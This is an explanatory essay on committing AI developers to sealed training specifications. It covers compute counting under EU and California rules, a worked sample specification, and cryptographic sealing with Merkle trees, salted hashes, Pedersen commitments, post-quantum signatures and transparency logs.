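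AI chips split long sums among many processors, and ordinary training software often adds the partial results in the order they arrive. That order affects rounding, so repeating the same training can give results that differ in the last digits, and the differences grow as training continues. Even the smallest difference changes the hash, so a verifier who repeats a segment of training has to compare the weights and decide how large a difference to accept. A dishonest developer could hide some changes within that margin.

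Choi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no two training runs return exactly the same weights. Since then DeepSeek has built software for V4 that keeps the order of addition fixed and makes training reproducible to the last bit. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the slowdown as minimal. The company wanted engineers to be able to repeat a failure exactly so they could find its cause more easily, and outside verification was not among its reasons.

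Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100 chips. Exact results are harder to get when a model is so large that several chips must share the work of each layer. The existing settings for exact results then reduce communication bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent, and the researchers propose custom software instead.

Exactness is thus mostly an engineering problem, and developers have their own reasons to solve it, but hardware errors will remain. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, or 100 to 1,000 errors in a run of ten million chip-hours. An honest developer's log will therefore contain some results that nobody can reproduce, and a dishonest developer could pass off false entries as hardware errors. The researchers list telling the two apart as an open problem.

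### Plans that change during the run

Officials don't redesign ballots after printing them, but training runs are often interrupted and sometimes changed partway through. *GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on saving checkpoints efficiently, mentions a run that needed more than 105 restarts and never went longer than 2.8 days without one. It also says that Llama 3's training was interrupted every three hours on average for 54 days, or more than 400 times. Engineers usually return to the last valid checkpoint, and sometimes skip a batch of data, change the numerical precision or alter part of the model before they continue. Rollbacks and missing batches are therefore normal in a training log, but a developer that had removed a stretch of training from its records would also leave gaps.

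Some teams plan to make changes during training. Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, started its 8-billion-parameter run on the premise that it didn't yet fully know the best recipe. It again made changes "mid-flight" to its 32-billion-parameter model as evidence came in. That run became unstable between about steps 70,000 and 80,000, and nobody could have specified beforehand the sequence of fixes that followed. Marin's engineers tried measures including limiting the size of updates and skipping outlying ones, with little effect, before they found a change that worked.

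Even so, a specification can contain rules for events whose timing nobody can predict. DeepSeek's software monitored training for sudden rises in the loss, the measure of the model's prediction error. After a rise, it returned to a slightly earlier point in training, used a more stable training method for a while and then resumed the normal one. A developer could seal a rule like that before the run. For changes that nobody foresaw, the developer would need an amendment, which is a dated and committed change to the sealed plan.

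Marin's practice shows that a team can change its methods and still commit itself in advance. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the team announced a predicted loss of 2.252 before launching a run of 10²³ FLOP. The finished model achieved a lower loss. The team had forecast the result but hadn't committed to a procedure.

Some training data doesn't exist when the run begins. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows the initial training on text, the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These answers, called rollouts, are the training data, so a developer can't commit to them with a Merkle root beforehand. Shavit sees no obvious way to extend advance commitments to this case, and Choi and colleagues exclude it from their method.

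Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest committing to the model's weights, the random seeds and the scoring rule, which together determine the rollouts. A verifier could then regenerate the same answers, provided the software repeats its calculations exactly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab obtained 1,000 identical outputs from a model in 2025, but that doing so reduced throughput by about 61.5 percent. A year later Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, needed only 3 percent more time per token to generate rollouts whose recorded probabilities the training software could match bit for bit.

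But seeds don't determine the responses from web searches or other live services, so if the model learns by using them, the developer also has to log those responses as they arrive. Equipment failures can also destroy part of the record. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), finished rollouts sit on the machines that generated them and can be lost when those machines shut down. A developer with this setup would have to commit to each rollout soon after the model produced it and note any rollouts it lost.

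### What an opening gives away

When officials open a spoiled ballot, they reveal a few random numbers that nobody will use again. A specification has no such disposable part, because a developer that opens the model's design to explain one training step reveals the design for the whole run, and perhaps much of the next model. Choi and colleagues' method requires the verifier to see the training data, weights and code, and to keep them secure.

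Baker and colleagues say that declarations of how a company uses its chips contain its core trade secrets, while declarations of which chips it owns are much less useful to a competitor. A list of a company's chips could in theory help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

A developer could publish its compute limit and keep the model's design secret, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose. It would have to commit to the limit and the design separately, as Punchscan's designers made separate commitments for each page of a ballot.

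For the secret parts, Shavit suggests a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer would load its records into the cluster, which would compare them with the published hashes, repeat some of the training and release only the verdict. The public would have to trust the people who ran the check, whereas anyone can recompute an opened Punchscan ballot. Zero-knowledge proofs could restore public checking without revealing the records, if researchers can make them work for training at this scale.

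### Finding out too late

If Punchscan's first audit fails, the officials can make new tables before anyone votes. But if a mismatch is found after training, the model already exists. A regulator can penalise the developer but can't be sure of removing the model, because anyone with access to the weights, which for Llama 3.1 would fit on a single hard drive, can copy them undetectably.

Checks therefore have to come earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government before starting frontier runs. Later they might also have to submit a risk assessment or obtain approval, so that regulators could block a run they thought too risky. This is the closest equivalent of the audit before the election, but it is weaker because a regulator at this stage can examine only a plan that the developer may not follow, whereas Punchscan's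 auditors test the actual tables that will count the votes.

The verifier can test during the run whether the developer is following the plan. Shavit notes that inspectors who want to stop a forbidden run before it reaches the compute limit can look for runs at a fraction of that limit and sample chips continuously. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues sketch an audit that divides training into windows. The auditor commits to a new random seed for each window and reveals it when the window ends. The developer must answer before a deadline, and a missing answer counts as a failure. With weekly windows, a verifier could find a mismatch in the second week of a three-month run, early enough for someone with the authority to halt the run to do so.

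## Writing the specification

A sealed specification is useful only if someone can later check a disclosure against it. Its writer should therefore start with the statements the developer will have to make after the run, then work out which entries could confirm or contradict them.

### What developers have to disclose

The EU's AI Act sets duties covering both compute and data, with extra obligations for models above its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the current text, which requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will.

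The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) bring this duty forward to the planning stage. Companies reserve their chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. A company whose estimate is below the threshold must track the compute it actually uses. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

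A notification gives the number of FLOP to two significant figures and describes how the developer calculated it. The developer may use any method it believes is accurate to within 30 percent. For the first figure in the opening example, 1.2 × 10²⁵, that margin runs from 8.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.56 × 10²⁵, so a company whose true total was the revised 9 × 10²⁴ could have reported the first figure in good faith. A specification therefore has to fix the counting method as well as the number.

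The EU threshold may also change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) mentions an internal note that listed a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's priorities for the year. A specification should state its limit in FLOP, because the meaning of "below the EU threshold" could change.

Annex XI of the Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what the developer must document for regulators, including the compute, training time and energy used, the number of data points, and how the developer obtained and selected them. The public gets much less information. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form developers must publish by the time a model goes on the EU market. For text, the developer ticks one of three sizes: under 1 billion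 tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. It must also name each public dataset that makes up more than 3 percent of the public data of its kind, and the top 10 percent of the internet domains it scraped, by amount of content. For data licensed from rights holders, it need only say whether it has any and of what type.

A verifier could compare the names with a sealed list of datasets. The size range is nearly useless for this check, since the middle box covers everything from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

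*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. The Commission could not penalise anyone for a missing summary until 2 August 2026, when its power to impose fines began, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including its sources or owners, the period of collection and when they first used each dataset. They may give the number of data points as a general range. SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It requires developers to publish a report with each new model, but the report need not state the compute. Californian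 disclosures would therefore test the data entries in a specification much more than the compute entries.

### Three lists of fields

No official format exists for a specification. As of October 2026, the Commission had not even requested technical standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). However, a specification can borrow from several lists.

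At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their models before and during training. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) suggests eight kinds of information that these companies could share in advance. Three of them, on security, outside testing and the monitoring of risks, have little to do with compute or data. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that a company that downloads a model cannot tell whether the claims attached to it are true of those exact files. It proposes six training claims and six release claims, which the developer signs and ties to the hash of the finished model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) provides a form for the documentation that the EU requires.

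The table compares the entries on compute and data. The EU column combines the form with Annex XI, and a dash means a list has no separate entry.

| Subject | Belfield | Tan and colleagues | EU documentation | Known before the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of compute | Expected FLOP | – | Total FLOP | As an estimate or ceiling |
| Timing | Expected start and end | Actual start and end | Training time | Start yes, end as a limit |
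| Data | General description | Name and hash of each dataset, sampling policy | Type, origin, amount, selection | Yes for collected data, no for rollouts |
| Procedure | – | Code version, settings, random seeds | Description of about 400 words | Yes, with rules for the unexpected |
| Hardware | Site, owner, power source, capacity | Chip type, software versions | Energy used | Planned hardware yes, energy no |
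| Model size | – | – | Number of parameters | Yes |
| Finished model | Expected capabilities | Hash of the weights | Hash, where available | Only as a forecast |

Belfield's list has the right timing but is too general to rule out much. A developer that promised to train on "web text and licensed books" could keep that promise with almost any dataset. Tan and colleagues describe data and code far more precisely, but they record the type of chip and not how much computing it did. Their claims are also about a finished model, so they cannot show what the developer intended before training.

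The EU form comes closest to what regulators will ask for. Developers must keep old versions of it for ten years after the model goes on the market. However, Oliver and Bommasani require protection only against "unintended alterations", which does not cover a developer deliberately rewriting its own file.

A good specification would cover the EU's subjects, describe data and code as precisely as Tan and colleagues do, and follow Belfield in recording everything before training. Belfield argues that this would take little extra work because companies already have the information. Companies may be reluctant to publish it, since competitors could learn something about their costs and release plans from the dates, compute and data, but they can seal it without publishing it.

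### Exact values, ceilings and rules

A specification needs to be precise enough to rule out some later disclosures, but loose enough to stay true through ordinary engineering changes. "At most 10²⁶ FLOP" is too vague because it fits both figures in the opening example. "Exactly 500,000 steps on 4,096 chips, without interruption" is too rigid because it would probably be false within the first day.

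Exact values suit details that the developer has settled by the first training step and normally has no reason to change, such as the number of parameters, the starting weights, the code and the collected datasets. If any of these differs from the specification, the developer trained a different model from the one it described.

Ceilings suit quantities that depend on how smoothly the run goes, and the developer can calculate how much room to leave. After each failure, the run must repeat, on average, half the work done between checkpoints. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes and an interruption every three hours, as in Llama 3's training, the run repeats about 15 minutes of work in every three hours, or 8 percent. A ceiling 10 percent above the plan would allow for that, but a ceiling at twice the plan would need some other justification.

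A ceiling should also fall on the same side of any legal threshold as the planned compute. A developer that expects to use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP but sets its ceiling at 1.2 × 10²⁵ can cross 10²⁵ without telling anyone. If the ceiling is 9.8 × 10²⁴, the developer has to amend the specification before crossing the threshold, and the date of the amendment is evidence of when it knew it would cross.

Ranges are more useful in what a developer publishes than in the sealed text. Oliver and Bommasani's form gives the EU's AI Office a model's parameter count to two significant figures, while other companies see only a range such as 100 to 500 billion. A developer could likewise seal the exact number and publish the range.

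A rule for unpredictable events, like DeepSeek's for sudden rises in the loss, needs a trigger, an action and a limit. "Engineers may intervene if training becomes unstable" permits any intervention. A usable rule would be "If the loss rises 20 percent above its recent average, go back at most 2,000 steps and skip at most 100 batches." The limit matters most to a verifier, because without it a developer could remove any stretch of data and call it a repair. Rules also suit reinforcement learning, where the developer can fix the questions and the scoring program in advance.

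Lists of data also need a rule about grouping. The Commission tells developers not to split a public dataset when they measure whether it exceeds 3 percent, because a developer could otherwise divide a large dataset into small pieces and name none of them.

### What counts as one run

The compute ceiling is of little use unless the specification defines which computing counts toward it. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run and to include all later development by the same developer or on its behalf. For the 10²⁵ threshold, it generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used before that run.

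The Commission makes an exception for experiments, leaving out pilot runs that help only through what engineers learn from them. This is reasonable because nothing from those runs ends up in the model. But a developer could call the first fifth of its training a pilot, keep the weights and start the "real" run from there. The guidelines deal with this by counting the compute behind any weights the developer builds on or merges into the model. A specification can address the same problem by naming either a random seed or a parent model as the source of the starting weights.

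The guidelines' examples do not cover training steps that a run repeats after a restart. A specification should count these steps on a separate line. If they didn't count at all, a developer could keep extra training out of the total by describing it as repeated work.

Training that continues at another company is harder to handle. Under the Commission's indicative test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a second company adds 2.6 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.06 × 10²⁵, but the second company used just under a third of the original compute, so by this test neither company has to notify anyone. If the second company acted on the first's behalf, the first would have to count all the compute, but an outsider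 may not be able to tell whether it did. A specification avoids this problem if it includes the parent model's compute, whoever trained it.

Distillation can hide even more compute. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, a third of what it takes to train on one. Suppose a "teacher" model with 400 billion parameters generates 9 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best 3 trillion and includes them in the 15 trillion tokens used to train a 70-billion-parameter "student". Training the student takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and generating the teacher's tokens takes 7.2 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.35 × 10²⁵. If the developer counted only the generated tokens it kept, the total would be 8.7 × 10²⁴.

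The Commission requires developers to count the discarded tokens too, so this student is over the threshold. But developers don't have to count the teacher's own training or the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data. The developer could apparently reduce its total to 6.3 × 10²⁴ by publishing everything the teacher generated, without changing the student.

Reinforcement learning raises the same question about discarded text. If a model generates four tokens for each one it trains on, generation takes eight FLOP per parameter and the update takes six, so a total that covered only the updates would leave out more than half of the compute. The Commission's rule on discarded synthetic data seems to cover the model's discarded answers, but it exempts the training of the separate models that score them.

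Laws differ on which compute to count, and may change, so a specification should list compute separately for pre-training, repeated steps, synthetic data, reinforcement learning, and the training of parent and teacher models. A verifier can then add up the categories a particular law counts. Recording every category also gives the developer less reason to move compute between them.

### Changing a sealed specification

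An amendment should name the field, give the old and new entries and the reason for the change, and state the first training step it affects. The developer should seal the amendment before that step runs. Otherwise, the developer could try a change, see the result and then decide whether to record it.

Sealing an amendment need not delay an urgent repair. Computing a commitment takes seconds, so the team could seal a two-line description of the change, resume training and seal the full explanation within three days. If someone forgets, the developer should still be able to file an amendment marked as late, with the training steps run in the meantime recorded as outside the specification. Rejecting late amendments would give honest engineers a reason to hide the mistake.

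Developers can be allowed to amend most fields, including the amount of data, the hardware and the compute ceiling. The starting weights and the record of data already used can't be amended, because they describe the past. The rule for counting compute should also stay fixed, or a developer close to its ceiling could redefine compute to stay under it. If the rule has an error, the developer can report the total under both the original and corrected rules.

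The original has to stay on record beside every amendment. The Commission's form for training data similarly has a version number and links to earlier versions, but developers need to update it only every six months unless a change is significant, and a whole training run can fit between updates. Keeping the original also exposes gradual drift. Ten amendments that each raise the compute ceiling by a modest 8 percent together more than double it.

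### A sample specification

Heron is an invented language model. Its developer seals the following specification on 25 January 2027.

| Field | Entry | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | 90 billion parameters, all used for every token | Exact |
| 2. Starting weights | Random, from a recorded seed; no parent model | Exact |
| 3. Code | One version, identified by its hash | Exact |
| 4. Datasets | Own web crawl 60%, public datasets 24%, licensed archives 12%, synthetic text 4%; a hash for each | Exact |
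| 5. Excluded data | No biological sequences, no users' conversations | Exact |
| 6. Length of pre-training | At most 15 trillion tokens, in 500,000 steps | Ceiling |
| 7. Learning rate (size of each adjustment) | Constant to step 400,000, then falling until step 500,000 | Exact |
| 8. Reinforcement learning | Fixed questions and scoring program; at most 1.2 trillion tokens generated and 0.3 trillion trained on | Rule and ceiling |
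| 9. Compute | Planned 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP; at most 9.8 × 10²⁴ with repeated steps | Ceiling |
| 10. Counting rule | Includes discarded synthetic text and answers; lists the teacher's training separately | Rule |
| 11. Hardware | At most 4,096 H100 chips at one named site, for 7.5 million chip-hours | Ceiling |
| 12. Dates | Start 1 February 2027, end by 30 April | Exact and ceiling |
| 13. Restarts | Return to the latest checkpoint, at most 30 minutes old; log repeated steps | Rule |
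| 14. Instability | If loss rises 20% above its recent average, go back at most 2,000 steps and skip at most 100 batches; at most 20 times | Rule |
| 15. Amendments | Sealed before the first affected step; the original stays on record | Rule |

A verifier can check whether these entries fit together before training starts. Pre-training takes 6 × 90 billion × 15 trillion, or 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating the synthetic text adds 4.8 × 10²³, since the teacher has 200 billion parameters and produced 1.2 trillion tokens, including the half that the developer discarded. Reinforcement learning adds 3.8 × 10²³, for a total of 9.0 × 10²⁴. Repeating 8 percent of pre-training would bring the total to 9.6 × 10²⁴, just under the ceiling. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, so that much computation needs about 6.7 million chip-hours, which also fits. Belfield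 recommends this kind of comparison because mismatched figures give a regulator a reason to ask questions.

By 12 March, Heron has reached step 311,000 and is still improving steadily. The developer decides to train it on another 3 trillion tokens from the same datasets, so some documents will appear a second time. It seals this amendment the same day:

| Field | Original | Amended |
|---|---|---|
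| 6. Length of pre-training | 15 trillion tokens, 500,000 steps | 18 trillion tokens, 600,000 steps |
| 7. Learning rate | Falls from step 400,000 to 500,000 | Falls from step 480,000 to 600,000 |
| 9. Compute | Planned 9.0 × 10²⁴, at most 9.8 × 10²⁴ | Planned 1.06 × 10²⁵, at most 1.16 × 10²⁵ |
| 11. Hardware | 7.5 million chip-hours | 8.9 million chip-hours |
| 12. Dates | End by 30 April | End by 31 May |

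The amendment first affects step 400,000, where the learning rate would have started to fall, so it is in time. It also takes Heron past 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer has known this since 12 March at the latest, so it must notify the Commission by 26 March.

The original specification now protects the developer, because a regulator who had only the amended version in 2028 could conclude that the developer had meant to cross the threshold from the start and should have given notice in January.

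## Sealing the specification and the log

Heron's developer has its specification ready on 25 January 2027, a week before training starts. Sealing it takes six steps:

1. Write the specification in a canonical form, so that the same content always gives the same bytes.
2. Give each field its own random salt, and hash the field's name, salt and value together.
3. Combine the field hashes in a Merkle tree to get one root.
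4. Sign the root with the company's key.
5. Post the root and the signature on the public register.
6. Store the specification and the salts safely.

### From fifteen fields to one root

A hash depends on exact bytes. Suppose the developer's software writes Heron's compute field with the planned figure first, and a newer version in 2029 writes the ceiling first. The content is the same but the hash is different, so an honest developer would fail the check. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, give rules that prevent this for JSON, a common text format for structured data. Software that follows them strips the spaces between elements, sorts the names alphabetically and encodes the text in one standard way. The compute field then always comes out as

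`{"ceiling":"9.8e24","planned":"9.0e24","unit":"FLOP"}`

The figures are in quotation marks because the rules store plain numbers as 64-bit floating-point values, which are exact for whole numbers only up to about 9 × 10¹⁵. Near 10²⁵, neighbouring values are about two billion apart. Some software would round an exact FLOP count and some would keep every digit, producing different hashes. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text. The format must also fix the number of digits, since "9.8e24" and "9.80e24" are different texts. Accented letters can also produce different hashes, because some have two encodings that look identical on screen and the rules don't convert one to the other. The simplest solution is to allow only unaccented letters in names.

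For the salts, the developer can follow Reilly (2026), in *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records*, a draft standard for registers of the AI systems that companies use. Each field gets its own commitment:

c = H(name, 0, salt, 0, value)

The zeros separate the parts. Including the name prevents a developer from presenting the commitment to one field as the commitment to another.

Without the salt, a rival could find the committed compute figure by hashing every possible value and checking which one matches. A figure between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, given to three significant digits, has 2,700 possible values (900 for each power of ten), and a laptop could hash them all in a few milliseconds. Reilly requires salts of at least 128 bits, so each candidate figure has at least 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts. A machine that tried 10²¹ salts a second would need about ten billion years to rule out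 one figure.

Each field needs a separate salt because opening a field reveals its salt. If all fifteen fields shared one salt, a journalist who received the opening of Heron's start date could test the 2,700 compute figures as easily as if there were no salt.

A tree with fifteen leaves has four levels, so the developer can open the compute field and keep the other fourteen hidden by handing over the field, its salt and four hashes. With SHA-256, the four hashes take up 128 bytes.

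The signature shows who posted the root. Tan and colleagues sign their training claims with Sigstore, an existing system for signing software, so a register doesn't need a new one. The sealed fields should also include the developer's name and the run number. Otherwise a rival could copy the posted root, sign it with its own key, wait for Heron's developer to open the seal, and then claim to have had the same plan.

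### A tree for the data

The specification contains a hash for each dataset, and this hash is the root of a much larger tree. Dividing a dataset the size of Llama 3.1's, with 15.6 trillion tokens, into shards (files) of a million tokens gives a tree with 15.6 million leaves. That number is between 2²³ and 2²⁴, so the tree has 24 levels, and a proof that one shard belongs to it consists of 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

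The whole tree contains about 31 million hashes and takes up one gigabyte. At four bytes of text per token, the dataset is about 62 terabytes. A processor core that hashes a gigabyte per second would take 17 hours to hash it, and a hundred cores would take about ten minutes.

A publisher that wants proof about one article should not have to see a million tokens of other people's text. The developer can build a small tree inside each shard, with one leaf per document. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the small tree adds ten levels, and the proof for an article grows to 1,088 bytes. The developer doesn't have to store the small trees, because it can rebuild one from its shard when someone asks.

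Documents need salts too. A membership proof includes the hash of the neighbouring document. If that document were a well-known book and its hash had no salt, anyone with a copy could confirm that the developer had used it. Salts for 15.6 billion documents would fill about 250 gigabytes. Instead of storing them, the developer can keep one secret key and compute each salt from the key and the document's number, as Punchscan's software did. The developer controls the salts either way, so if anyone later derives random seeds from the root, the developer could try many sets of salts until it got a seed it liked.

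### Adding up hidden numbers

Nobody can calculate with values hidden in hashes. Heron's planned compute is the sum of figures for pre-training, synthetic text and reinforcement learning, and with hash commitments a verifier has to see all three to check the total. Pedersen commitments, named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, make it possible to check the sum without seeing its parts:

C = gᵐ · hʳ mod p

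Here m is the hidden number, r is a random number that serves as a salt, and p is a large prime. "Mod p" means taking the remainder after division by p. The numbers g and h are public, and nobody should know which power of g gives h. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their hidden numbers, because the exponents add.

This example uses p = 23, g = 2 and h = 3, which are far too small for real use. A commitment to 3 with r = 4 is 2³ · 3⁴ = 648, which leaves remainder 4 when divided by 23. A commitment to 5 with r = 2 is 2⁵ · 3² = 288, which leaves 12. The product of the two remainders is 48, which leaves 2. A direct commitment to 8 with r = 6 also leaves 2, so a verifier who learns only the total, 8, and the combined random number, 6, can confirm that the two hidden figures add up to 8.

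Exponents wrap around once they pass a certain size, so a developer could enter a huge value that acts like a negative number and lowers the total. The verifier therefore also needs proof that each hidden number lies in a sensible range.

A more serious weakness is that anyone who finds the power connecting g and h can open a commitment they made to more than one value. In the example, 2⁸ = 256 leaves remainder 3, so h = g⁸. Anyone who knows this can work out that the first commitment, 4, opens to 3 with r = 4 and also to 5 with r = 1, since 2⁵ · 3 = 96 also leaves remainder 4. For numbers of realistic size, no ordinary computer can feasibly find the power, but a large quantum computer could.

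Pedersen commitments are perfectly hiding, so even a powerful quantum computer could not recover the hidden number from one. But a developer with such a computer could open an old commitment to any number. The main purpose of sealing a training plan is to prevent this, so Pedersen commitments are the wrong choice for the main record. No known quantum method would do comparable damage to a good hash function.

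A developer can combine hashes and Pedersen commitments by sealing every field with a hash, adding Pedersen commitments for the few compute figures that someone may want to add up, and putting each figure m and its random blinding value r inside the hashed field. If a quantum computer later makes the Pedersen commitments useless as evidence, the hash still fixes the original numbers.

### Signatures and hashes in late 2026

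The EU requires documentation to be kept for ten years, so someone may have to check Heron's seal in 2037. The signature is the part most likely to fail by then.

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The companies have not said which algorithms are affected. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) also reports that from 15 March 2027 Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys for ECDSA P-256, a widely used signature algorithm. That is seven weeks after Heron's seal, so its developer would be unwise to sign with P-256.

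The obvious replacement is ML-DSA, a US standard for signatures that should withstand quantum computers. It relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November, Anthropic's researchers reported a faster quantum method for solving some of these problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that the new method needs vastly more computation to break ML-DSA as standardised than older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. The group expects the method to improve. It recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that each scheme can be replaced quickly.

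A register can follow this advice with little extra storage. In a comparison by Regenscheid (2026), signatures from the strongest version, ML-DSA-87, take up 4,595 bytes, while those from 3,072-bit RSA, an older method, take up 384. The larger size is a burden for satellite navigation, but a register stores only one signature per seal. The developer could add a second signature from a scheme built only on hash functions, so that a forger would have to break both schemes.

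Each entry should also name the algorithms it uses, because new attacks can weaken even recent schemes. In July 2026, Anthropic's model found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard. Aumasson (2026) reports in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that the attack cut the estimated strength of one version from 128 bits to at most 108. Breaking that version would take at least a million times less computation than the designers intended, though it is still impractical.

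SHA-256 is more secure, with no known practical attack. Aumasson expects that language models will not break symmetric cryptography, the branch that includes hash functions. The evidence is indirect because it concerns AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, rather than a hash function. Anthropic's model improved an attack on AES reduced from ten rounds to seven but found no attack on the full cipher.

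OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October does not make hash functions easier to break in practice. The hypothesis said that a basic kind of logic puzzle takes exponentially longer to solve as it grows, and anyone can write an attack on a hash function as such a puzzle. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

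A longer hash is a sensible precaution because some of the AI companies' findings remain secret. According to Stern (2026), the NSA's list of approved algorithms includes SHA-384 and SHA-512 for general use but not SHA-256. Using SHA-512 increases the proof for a data shard from 768 to 1,536 bytes, which is too small an increase to be a good reason to reject it.

### Renewing an old seal

If a signature scheme is broken, anyone could forge a "2027 specification" with the developer's old key, and the developer could disown a genuine one by calling it a forgery. To prevent this, the developer can timestamp the old root, signature and proof of date again under a newer scheme while the old scheme still works. A verifier in 2037 can then see that the old signature existed before anyone could have forged it. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) requires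 US agencies to remove as much quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030. Anyone whose seal depends on an older signature should renew the seal before then.

With a weak hash function, an attacker may be able to create two new inputs that share a hash (a collision) without being able to find an input that matches an existing hash. This has been true of SHA-1, an older function, since researchers produced a collision in 2017. A seal posted before collisions were feasible still binds the developer, who would have had to create both versions before posting it. If matching an existing hash also became feasible, the developer could present a new statement that matches the old seal.

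Reilly handles a change of hash function with a bridging record, which links the last hash of the old register to the first entry of the new one. This preserves the order of the entries but doesn't protect their contents if the old function later fails completely. A developer could then replace an old entry with another that has the same old hash, and the bridging record would still match. To prevent this, the developer has to hash the original fields and salts again with the new function while the old one is still sound, and post the result. When a field is opened, the verifier checks the same field and salt against both commitments. The developer doesn't have to open anything at renewal, but it must still have everything it sealed, including the 62 terabytes of training data if the data tree is to remain verifiable.

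### Proving the date

A developer could write any date on its own seal, so that date doesn't prove when the seal was made. The oldest solution is a trusted timestamp, for which the developer sends the root to an outside service that adds the time and signs both. The service never sees the specification. But the verifier has to trust one organisation to be honest and to keep its key secure, because whoever controls the key can backdate anything.

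Public logs spread that trust more widely. Certificate Transparency, which Laurie and colleagues describe, records the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. Whoever submits a certificate gets a signed timestamp from the log. If the log later fails to include the certificate, the timestamp is evidence against the log's operator. Website owners can watch the log for certificates they never asked for, although it doesn't prevent anyone from issuing a false one. Regulators and competitors could watch a register of training runs in the same way.

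The log is a single Merkle tree that grows at its right-hand edge, and its current root, called the head, covers every entry so far. Suppose the log had four entries and the head K, and now has seven entries. To prove that the first four are unchanged, the operator supplies only L, the hash that covers the three new ones. The verifier checks that H(1, K, L) equals the new head. Such a proof needs at most one more hash than the tree has levels, so a log with a million entries needs no more than 21 hashes.

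Laurie and colleagues admit that this design has a gap, because a log's operator can show different lists to different people. A dishonest operator could show a European regulator a list containing Heron's plan with a ceiling of 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and an American court a list with a ceiling of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each list would pass every check on its own, so only someone who compared the two heads would notice.

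Independent witnesses can make that comparison routine. Each witness remembers the last head it signed, and signs the next one only after receiving proof that the new list extends the old. Readers accept a head only if enough witnesses have signed it. With five witnesses and four required signatures, any two groups of signers share at least three members, so the operator would need three dishonest witnesses to get two conflicting lists accepted. If only three signatures were required, one dishonest witness could be enough. However, requiring four means that the register stops when two witnesses are offline. Witnesses never see the sealed contents, so competitors, universities and regulators from different countries could all serve.

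Reilly would have the operator publish a head at least once a day, obtain an outside timestamp for it and deposit it in an independent archive. A verifier that can't confirm the outside timestamp must not call the record verified. Daily heads are frequent enough for a plan sealed a week before training, but not for an urgent amendment. Heron runs about 8,000 steps a day, so a daily head can't show whether the developer sealed the change before or after the first step it affected. Hourly heads would reduce the uncertainty to about 330 steps.

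Frequent posting can reveal information even when the entries are sealed. Competitors can infer from a new entry that a run is about to start, and a burst of amendments suggests that it is in trouble. Reilly recommends posting batches on a fixed schedule. A developer could post one root every hour whether or not anything had changed, and let only the regulator see which hours contained real changes.

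### Sealing several plans and opening one

A developer unsure of how Heron will turn out could seal two plans on 25 January, one with a ceiling of 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and one with 1.2 × 10²⁵, and in May open only the one that fits the result. It could even seal a separate plan for each of the 2,700 possible compute figures and later appear to have predicted the exact result.

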